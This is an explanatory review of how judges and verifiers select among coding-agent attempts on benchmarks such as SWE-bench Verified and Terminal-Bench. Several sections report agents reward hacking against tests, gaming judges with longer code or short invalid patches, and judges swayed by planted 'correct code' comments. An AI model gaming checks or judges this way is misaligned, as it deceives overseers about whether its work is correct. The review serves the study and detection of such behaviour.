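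Fourteen submissions from Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of them were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, three were too slow, and one missed an unusual case. Treating a failed held-out test as a sign of cheating would therefore have been wrong half the time, but all 14 programs were faulty, which is what matters for selection. Three other heuristic solutions, all by Claude Code, passed the held-out tests because those tests came from the same incomplete suite as the visible ones. The check for altered files flagged only Gemini CLI, mostly for deleting the test script after its program had passed. The flagged programs were correct.

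The judges did better. The 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code included 12 confirmed cases. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no cases and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors. On the nine problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms, though most of these errors were debatable. Because people did not review every submission, these figures would omit any exploit that no detector flagged.

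Contest programs are short, and their exploits can be fairly obvious. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on a much harder set of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them free of exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, with instructions to make the exploits subtle, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it read several together. Judges also did better when more of the conversations in a group were free of exploits. Both findings favour showing a judge several candidates at once, as R4P and CodeMonkeys do. Exploits recognisable only by understanding the purpose of the code were harder to detect than those visible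 in its form.

### The judge as a target

Comments in a program can help a judge or mislead it. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect reward hacking during training, found that 93% of the cheating solutions in one of its test sets named the shortcut in a comment, so a judge that reads comments could catch most of them. But R2E-Gym's judge relied on an agent's confident remarks about an incorrect patch.

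Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how much a remark in a program can change a model's verdict on it. They took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong program for each problem, and removed all comments. They then added the words "correct code" at the top of each program and asked several models to judge the programs again. The table shows the results for Python.

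| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, no comment | Wrong programs accepted, with comment | Correct programs accepted, no comment | Correct programs accepted, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 64.2% | 82.8% |

The comment made every judge more lenient towards both correct and wrong programs. Without comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted correct programs 3.3 times as often as wrong ones. This ratio, which sets the precision ceiling, falls to 2.4 if every program has the comment and to 1.9 if only the wrong ones do. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

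These judges are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may err in the opposite direction. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. As with a strict threshold, these rejections do little harm if the pool contains several correct candidates.

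Those designs were not written to raise the judge's score, but a model trained on a judge's scores can learn what raises them. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages using judges that looked at source code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team avoided this with a judge that based its score on what happened when a program clicked, scrolled and typed on the page. A Best-of-N system that uses a judge that reads code doesn't cause this drift itself. But if a developer trained the generating model against a similar judge, the pool may already be full of candidates that the judge scores too highly, and the judge would then be a weak second check on the tests.

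## How much selection gains for current coding agents

How many points selection adds depends on the agent as well as the selector. If single attempts succeed 75% of the time and coverage (the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves) is 82%, even a perfect selector can add only seven points. The share of the possible gain that a selector achieves is therefore a fairer way to compare selectors used with different agents.

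### Checklists for two small agents

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, by researchers at Scale AI, has a judge grade each patch against a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the repository and writes 13 to 26 criteria for the issue, each weighted from 1 to 3. They cover how much code a patch should change, the issue's requirements, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and run-time behaviour. GPT-5 then reads the issue and the patch and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

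For the SymPy bug, a checklist might require that kern has a value before the code reads it (weight 3), that the reported input produces an expression (3), that the patch changes only the parsing code (2), and that the patch leaves the existing tests unchanged (1). The patch that suppresses the error and returns nothing would meet only the last two and score 3/9, or 0.33.

Two small open models each generated 16 patches per SWE-bench Verified task. For Qwen3-32B, a randomly chosen patch succeeded 22.6% of the time and coverage was 51.4%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%.

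| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B: success | Qwen3-32B: share of possible gain | Qwen3-Coder: success | Qwen3-Coder: share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Most similar to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Judge that scores the patch directly | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
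| Checklist | 40.6% | 62% | 54.2% | 56% |

The method in the first row uses no judge. It picks the patch whose text is most similar to the rest, so it doesn't need correct fixes to match exactly, which they seldom do. It did almost as well as selecting patches with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The experiment put the tests at a disadvantage. The researchers used them without the repository's regression tests or a judge to break ties, and all 16 patches scored 0 if the test writer produced no usable file. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a checklist would beat a hybrid score. R2E-Gym's hybrid rule reached 51% success and captured about 55% of the possible gain, but with a different agent and 26 candidates.

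The judging models were also far stronger than the models that wrote the patches. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of the same benchmark with a single attempt. A developer who can afford to use it to write a checklist would usually do better to use it to write the patch. The results show how well a strong judge can sort a weak agent's work, which is useful for training small models. But a developer using the strongest available agent has no stronger model to use as a judge.

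### Judges that learn from test results

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain of 13.2 percentage points. Its 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and its judge raised this to 68.2% by choosing among eight attempts. The R2E-Gym judge reached only 59.4% on the same candidates and stopped improving at about five candidates. An OpenHands judge reached 59.6%, and its results fluctuated beyond three candidates.

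The new judge reasons about what each test would do, writes a predicted test report, and gives a verdict of 0 or 1. The system averages three verdicts per patch. But the judge's input includes the hidden tests and the project's own fix, which the older judges didn't get and a programmer with a new bug doesn't have. Another model simulated the output of the agent's commands during these runs. It was also given the fix, so its output may have given the agent hints. The 68.2% therefore doesn't measure what selection can achieve for a user.

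Even when shown the answer, the judge was right about only 75% of patches, and a 72-billion-parameter version was right about 77%. Predicting what code will do is hard for a model even when it is told which tests matter. In a comparison using 4,000 training examples, having the judge write out its reasoning first raised its accuracy from 58% to 71%. When Sun, Song and colleagues trained an agent with a judge that skipped the reasoning, the agent began to submit short, invalid patches that the judge wrongly passed.

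In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge that reads only the task and the trajectory. They first trained it on about 10,000 explanations from GPT-5.5 of why some runs succeeded and others on the same issue failed. They then used reinforcement learning on a much larger set of runs, rewarding each verdict that matched the test results. The judge's accuracy on 43,445 new runs was 78%, up from 57% before training.

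About 66% of those runs had succeeded, so a judge that always answered YES would have been 66% accurate. On the tasks from R2E-Gym, the trained judge was 62% accurate, while always answering YES would have scored 68%. Overall, the trained judge accepted 85% of successful runs and 36% of failed ones. At those rates, 82% of the runs it accepts would be correct if two thirds of all candidates were correct, but only 37% would be if a fifth were.

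Hu and Chong measured the judge's verdicts but did not use them to choose among candidates. Selecting with the judge could help less than those ceilings suggest, because part of its accuracy may come from recognising easy issues. A YES/NO verdict also leaves all accepted candidates tied, so a selector would need another way to choose between them.

### How LLM-as-a-Verifier scores candidates

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses an ordinary language model, with no special training, as the judge. The model reads the task and two trajectories, then rates each trajectory on a 20-level scale. The system scores each trajectory by averaging the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This is meant to give finer distinctions than the single rating the model writes.

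Suppose the judge gives trajectory A a 50% chance of a rating of 18, 30% of 19 and 20% of 16, and gives trajectory B 50%, 10% and 40% for the same ratings. The most likely rating is 18 for both, so an ordinary judge would report a tie. The average rating is 17.9 for A and 17.3 for B, which puts A ahead.

The system asks about three criteria separately: whether the trajectory meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show signs of failure. It repeats each rating eight times and averages all the results. After scaling the scores R to lie between 0 and 1, it turns each comparison into a preference:

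preference for A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))).

The system selects the candidate with the highest average preference. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates would take 190 comparisons, so the system first compares each candidate with two others, then compares every candidate with the few that did best. With three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons.

An example from Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work, shows the effect of averaging. Two agents had rewritten a slow database query, but only one had checked its version against the original database. Over 100 trials, a judge with an ordinary five-point scale scored the correct run higher 12 times and gave both runs the same score 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. With averaging over 20 levels, there were no ties, and the correct run scored higher 77 times. The wrong run scored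 higher in the other 23 trials, which never happened with the five-point scale.

Across many pairs of one correct and one wrong run, using 20 rating levels raised the judge's accuracy at picking the correct run from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 ratings instead of using one gave a similar improvement, from 74.7% to 77.5%. If a pool contains one correct and one wrong candidate, a random choice is right half the time, so a judge with pairwise accuracy A captures a share 2A − 1 of the possible gain over random choice. A judge with 77.5% accuracy therefore captures 55% of that gain.

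The measured shares of the possible gain were lower. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 made five attempts per task, and selection raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%, with coverage at 92.1%. That is 38% of the possible gain, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so selection added three solved tasks out of a possible eight. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was only about a quarter. The three candidates for each task came from MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% by itself and selection reached 78.2%, a gain of 1.4 points for a developer who would otherwise have used that model.

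The pairwise accuracy may be higher than these shares imply because the pairs came from several agent systems. Runs by one model in one system probably resemble each other more, which makes the correct one harder to recognise.

### A second test of the same judge

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) applied this judge to two other agents on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each agent made three attempts per task, and the model that wrote the patches also judged them.

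| | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Chosen by the judge from three | 75.9% | 74.3% |
| Coverage with three | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| Share of possible gain | 6% | 21% |
| Cost compared with one attempt | 3.5 times | 4.2 times |

The first gain, 0.4 points or about two tasks, could be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same agent without any judge varied by around 1.4 points. The second gain, 1.7 points, is more likely to be real. But at over four times the price, it would be worth paying for only if a failed patch costs far more than an extra attempt.

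In this repeat of the experiment, models judged their own trajectories, whereas in the original, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged trajectories by other models. A model may miss its own mistakes. But a developer with access to only one model can still use self-judgement, so these results are relevant in practice.

### When the leading candidates almost tie

Averaging removes exact ties but doesn't make the remaining differences meaningful. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines LLM-as-a-Verifier's scores for 180 runs on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks. Of these scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 tasks the top two candidates were less than 0.02 apart.

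The preference formula may explain part of this clustering. Since R lies between 0 and 1, no preference can be above 0.73 or below 0.27, and the average preference within a pool stays close to 0.5. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a small gap is harmless if it reliably favours the correct candidate. But if the judge's scores vary by more than the gap between ratings of the same pair, the choice depends on chance.

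Agent-as-a-Verifier collects new evidence instead of asking for a finer opinion. It works in four stages:

1. One model lists the claims that a finished run depends on. Another turns the task description into a list of requirements, without seeing the run, so that the agent's own account can't lower the standard.
2. For each requirement, a model proposes a check, such as running a program on a certain input or inspecting a file.
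3. A second model carries out the check on a copy of the agent's finished work, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate.
4. Ordinary software, not a model, combines the results into a verdict on a five-step scale from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes counts as no evidence.

The selector picks the candidate with the best verdict. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested it on five runs for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice of run could affect the result only on the other 36.

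| Selector | Correct choices on the 36 tasks |
|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written scores, GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, averaged probabilities, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 |

The first and third rows use the same model, but the first lacks the averaging central to LLM-as-a-Verifier's design, because GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't provide its probabilities. The advantage over the full version is about two tasks. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring rule, which counts a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied runs passed. A system that had to submit one run would sometimes pick one that failed.

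The paper doesn't report how well a random choice would do. On each of the 36 tasks, between one and four of the five runs passed, so a random choice would succeed on between 7 and 29 tasks on average. Choosing correctly on 30 tasks therefore achieves between 17% and 79% of the possible gain over random choice.

The six failures had three causes. On two tasks, the verifier ran checks that compared the agent's result with files the agent had produced, so it approved a wrong answer. On two others, it rejected the only correct run because it read one phrase of the task too literally. The last two required software that the test environment couldn't run. A stronger verifying model avoided some other mistakes but still treated the agent's own output as independent evidence.

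Checking each run took tens of minutes, while generating it took about three minutes and each LLM-as-a-Verifier comparison took a few seconds. The extra time may be easier to justify when the agent can use the results to revise its work. In a separate experiment, the slower verifier sent failed checks back to a working agent, which then solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63. On CyberGym, a set of software security tasks, it solved 45 of 50 instead of 37. These gains come from revision, so they don't measure how well the verifier selects among finished candidates.

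Of the methods in this section, Agent-as-a-Verifier comes closest to combining tests with a judge, because models design and review the checks but code produces much of the evidence. The checklist method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, SWE-CRITIX and the judges of single steps in SWE-VERIFIER all choose without running new tests. Those that read trajectories can still see the output of any tests the agent ran.

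### Judging a few steps instead of whole runs

Zou and colleagues designed SWE-VERIFIER to avoid running several complete attempts. A small model with 4 billion parameters scores each action the agent proposes. The agent carries out the action if the score is high enough; otherwise it proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. There is only one trajectory, so the method can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

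To train the small model, the researchers took steps from successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and sampled five possible actions at each one. They carried out the actions, recorded what happened, and had GPT-5.6 score each action. The model learned to predict an action's outcome and value before the agent takes it.

MiniMax-M2.7's success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost of an ordinary attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 1.13 times the cost. These costs exclude running the small model. The agents considered alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, or between one and two steps per task. A selector choosing among three complete attempts would achieve similar gains if it captured 21–26% of the possible improvement, but generating those attempts would cost more.

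These gains are only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and for MiniMax the researchers chose the threshold using 202 of the 500 test tasks. The DeepSeek result is the fairer test because they used a single threshold without tuning it. Much of the improvement appeared even when the small model had no special training, with success rates of 76.9% and 73.6%. For MiniMax, training mainly reduced the number of interventions, from 12.6% of steps to 3.4%.

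More frequent judging did not help. On the 202 tasks that Zou and colleagues chose because their outcomes varied, MiniMax solved 68.5% without a judge. One version of the trained judge raised this to 72.3% when it intervened at fewer than 0.5% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it chose every action. Zou and colleagues suggest that the training examples were too easy. The examples contrasted clearly different actions from strong and weak models, while one agent's proposals at a given step may differ only slightly.

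Telling MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and instructing it to make them diverse, did more damage, reducing its success on the full benchmark to about 70%. The agent switched from exploring the code to fixing it at different times than before, so searching for alternatives seems to have disrupted its normal way of working.

### Why stronger agents gain fewer points

The table lists the experiments that report all the numbers needed. The entries "over 16", "over 5" and "over 3" give the number of attempts, with "over" added because selecting among them takes extra work.

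| Agent | Judge | N | Possible gain (points) | Share achieved | Actual gain (points) | Cost (one attempt = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 16 | 28.8 | 62% | 18.0 | over 16 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 16 | 26.0 | 56% | 14.6 | over 16 |
| GPT-5.5 (Terminal-Bench) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 9.0 | 38% | 3.4 | over 5 |
| Three different models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 8.3 | 25% | 2.1 | over 3 |
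| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same model | 3 | 8.0 | 21% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | The same model | 3 | 6.7 | 6% | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Both the possible gain from selection and the share of it achieved are smaller for the stronger agents. From Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the possible gain falls by a factor of 3.6 and the share achieved by a factor of 2.9, so the actual gain is about a tenth as large.

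By a rough estimate, most of the fall in the possible gain comes from drawing fewer candidates, and the rest comes from the agents' strength. The estimate assumes that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The curves that match the published figures imply that, with only three attempts, coverage would have been about 35% for Qwen3-32B and 52% for Qwen3-Coder. The possible gain would then be about 12 points for each agent, compared with 7 to 8 points for MiniMax and DeepSeek.

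Stronger agents could draw more candidates, but the room for selection to improve results may not grow for long. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues doubled GPT-5.4 nano's attempts from eight to sixteen, coverage barely rose. The agent almost never solved the remaining tasks, some of which may have had faulty tests.

Selectors capture a smaller share of the possible gain from stronger agents, plausibly because these agents' mistakes are harder to detect. The checklist experiment gives the cleanest evidence, because it used the same tasks, judge and N for both agents. All five selectors captured a smaller share with the stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder, though the drop was only 2 to 10 points. This fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models' wrong programs pass tests more often.

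But selection can also capture a large share of the possible gain when the agent is strong. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67% of tasks with a single attempt, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector still captured 78% of the possible gain. The judge's strength relative to the agent may matter more than the agent's own strength. The Qwen agents were judged by much stronger models, while MiniMax and DeepSeek judged themselves. No experiment in the table varies the judge while keeping a strong agent's candidates fixed, so we can't separate the effect of a weaker judge from the effect of harder mistakes.

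NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) suggests that self-judgement can work when an agent has more room to improve. Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 62.7% to 71.9% by running several agents in parallel and verifying its own results. On DeepSWE (here a benchmark of long software tasks, not the agent described earlier), its success rate rose from 24.6% to 34.5%. These gains of nine to ten points are much larger than MiniMax's and DeepSeek's, but the benchmarks were harder and the agent was less successful. Without coverage figures for the same runs, we can't tell whether NVIDIA had a better selector or just more room to improve.

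The share is unreliable when the possible gain is small. MiniMax's possible gain of 6.7 points is about 34 tasks, so a difference of five tasks would change the share by 15 percentage points. The difference between 6% and 21% in the two self-judging experiments is therefore weak evidence that one agent's mistakes were harder to spot. An experiment with many more tasks, or with repeated draws of each pool, could settle this.

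### Wrong candidates that the benchmark accepts

In all these figures, a solution counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests, but those tests can also miss errors. Sun, Chen and colleagues found an example in a Terminal-Bench task to write a fast routine that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. For 2 × 2 matrices, one agent used a shortcut that subtracts two numbers. If the numbers are huge and nearly equal, rounding turns their difference into zero and the eigenvector is wrong.

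The program got full marks on the benchmark, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that exposed the error. The benchmark's two correctness tests both reset the random number generator to the same seed, so they used the same single matrix of each size. A speed test used 100 more matrices per size but did not check the answers.

Sun, Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking. Nothing in their account suggests that the agent used knowledge of the hidden tests, so it looks more like an honest mistake. However, the agent kept the shortcut even though its own stress test had reported a failure. Either way, a selector gets no credit for rejecting this program, and if it submits a different run that fails the benchmark, that counts as an error.

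Wrong patches that the benchmark accepts inflate every success rate, but they distort the *gain* from selection only if selection changes how common they are. Leaving aside correct patches that the tests reject,

true gain = measured gain − increase in the share of submissions that are wrong but accepted.

An invented example shows why this matters most for strong agents.

| | Random choice | After selection | Change |
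|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct by the benchmark | 76% | 78% | +2 points |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 6% | +1 point |
| Actually correct | 71% | 72% | +1 point |

One extra point of undetected errors halves the real benefit here but would barely affect the 18-point gain for Qwen3-32B. Selection could also lower the share of undetected errors if the judge detects bugs that the hidden tests miss. The true gain would then be larger than the measured one.

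The results for the judge in *SWE-World* are especially likely to be inflated, because it predicts the outcome of the benchmark's tests. If the tests miss a bug, an accurate judge will predict that the buggy patch passes. The same concern applies less strongly to any judge trained on test results.

The error in coverage grows with N, because a larger pool has more chances to contain a wrong patch that passes. Suppose the hidden tests accept 2% of the agent's wrong patches on a task it can't solve. The benchmark would then record the task as covered 6% of the time with three candidates and 28% with 16. Some of the possible gain at large N may therefore be false, which would make the share that a careful selector captures look too low.

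The checklists provide a little evidence about how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. The Scale AI researchers looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. For a sample of 100 tasks, they had GPT-5 review the criteria those patches had failed. It classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, mostly because they pointed to a missed root cause or an unhandled case, and dismissed the other 46% as redundant, too specific or in conflict with the issue.

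That 54% is a share of criticisms, so it doesn't mean that half of those patches were wrong. GPT-5 had graded the patches, and no one ran code to confirm the problems. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark showed the opposite error, in which overly strict tests reject correct patches, so the net effect on any one selector is uncertain.

Researchers could measure how much selection improves correctness without reviewing the whole benchmark. They would need to examine the tasks where the selected patch and a randomly chosen one get different results, along with a sample of tasks where both pass. When both pass, the benchmark scores them equally, so its results don't show whether the selector avoids or prefers subtly wrong patches.
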